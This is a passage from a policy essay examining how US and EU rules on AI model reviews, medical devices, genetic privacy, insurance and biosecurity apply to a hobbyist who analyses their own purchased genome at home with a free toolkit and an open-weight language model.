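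The exemption may matter less for biology than the headlines suggest. By Ramkumar's account, a closed model qualifies for the review if it has state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity and hacking, so one that was excellent at designing viruses but poor at hacking would apparently not qualify either. The review is also voluntary, although industry executives told the Journal that skipping it would be risky.

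The argument for reviewing open models is that nobody can withdraw them after release. But a review could delay American open models while foreign ones remained available to download. The framework might also change. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report from China's state news agency 新华网, mentions that open models could face review later if their abilities jump. If the framework does change, adding biology to the trigger for review would do more for biosecurity than only ending the exemption for open models.

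A separate White House policy from July 2026 covers high-risk life-science research and calls for monitoring the dangers of AI, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). It makes researchers, institutions and funders responsible for reporting such work, so it is unlikely to affect people who analyse genomes at home.

### A hobbyist with a purchased genome

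Suppose a hobbyist in Ohio pays a company a few hundred dollars to sequence their genome. They download the variant file and a free toolkit, then analyze the file on a home computer using the toolkit and an open-weight language model. The toolkit reports a harmful variant in BRCA1. The table shows which rules apply to each party and how they would differ for a hobbyist in the EU.

| Party | United States | European Union |
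|---|---|---|
| Sequencing company | CLIA if it reports medical results; state privacy laws; limits on bulk transfers abroad | Diagnostics regulation if the test has a medical purpose; GDPR |
| Toolkit's author | FDA device rules, at least on paper | Probably none, if the author has no commercial activity |
| Model's developer | State AI laws if the model and company are large enough | AI Act, with the strictest duties for the largest models |
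| Hobbyist | No restriction on reading their own genome | GDPR exempts purely personal use; some countries restrict the test itself |

The toolkit's author is in the most uncertain legal position. In the United States, whether a product counts as a medical device depends on its intended use, even if it is free. A toolkit that tells patients which diseases or drug reactions to expect could therefore count as an unapproved device. A label such as "for research only" helps the author, but less so if the instructions are clearly written for patients. The FDA is unlikely to pursue a volunteer who has published some code, and copies would remain available if it did. European law is more lenient toward that volunteer, because the diagnostics regulation covers only products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays.

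Medical regulators are unlikely to act against the developer of the language model, since a general-purpose model has no specific medical use. Each party can therefore blame another, because the company supplied only data, the author only code, and the developer only a general tool. Free software licences also normally disclaim liability for errors. The hobbyist may have nobody to sue if they act on a false BRCA1 result.

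Regulators could close this gap by requiring approval for any software that interprets a genome for the public. That would catch some of the mistakes that have led consumers to needless treatment. But few volunteers could pay for a review, so free tools might disappear while people kept asking general chatbots the same questions and got worse answers. A narrower rule could exempt published code and require companies that sell interpretations to state which findings need confirmation in a clinical laboratory. This would address the most dangerous errors at little cost, but it would not help people who get free interpretations, such as the hobbyist in Ohio.

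France goes much further and forbids people to buy genetic tests outside medical care, research or the courts. A buyer risks a fine of €3,750. The ban prevents some false alarms, but it also denies people information about their own bodies, and they can get around it by ordering from abroad.

The BRCA1 report could also affect the hobbyist's insurance. GINA stops a health insurer from using it, but a life insurer in Ohio may ask about it. Insurers argue that they need to ask because people who know they are at high risk will otherwise buy more insurance at ordinary prices. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1% of people have a variant that triples their expected claims. If they buy insurance as often as everyone else, they raise average claims by 2%. If they are five times as likely to buy it, they make up nearly 5% of customers and raise average claims by almost 10%.

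Cheap sequencing strengthens the insurers' argument because more people will know their risk. It also strengthens the case for a ban, since people may avoid a useful test for fear of the consequences, and an insurer might act on a result that no laboratory has confirmed. A compromise would stop insurers from using genetic results for ordinary policies but let them ask about a few well-established variants when someone wants unusually large cover. Britain has a voluntary agreement along these lines.

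Because the hobbyist runs the model at home, no AI company receives the genome. If they used a hosted chatbot instead, HIPAA would not protect the data they sent it. A national law that protected genetic data regardless of who held it would close that gap and replace the current mixture of state rules. The main objection is that strict consent requirements could hinder the data sharing that variant interpretation depends on. Congress could reduce that problem by exempting bare variant classifications like those laboratories send to ClinVar, which reveal far less about a person than a whole genome.

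None of the biosecurity rules apply to what the hobbyist has done. They would become relevant only if the hobbyist ordered synthetic DNA, and even then the November policy would not require the supplier to screen the order, because the hobbyist would be paying with their own money.
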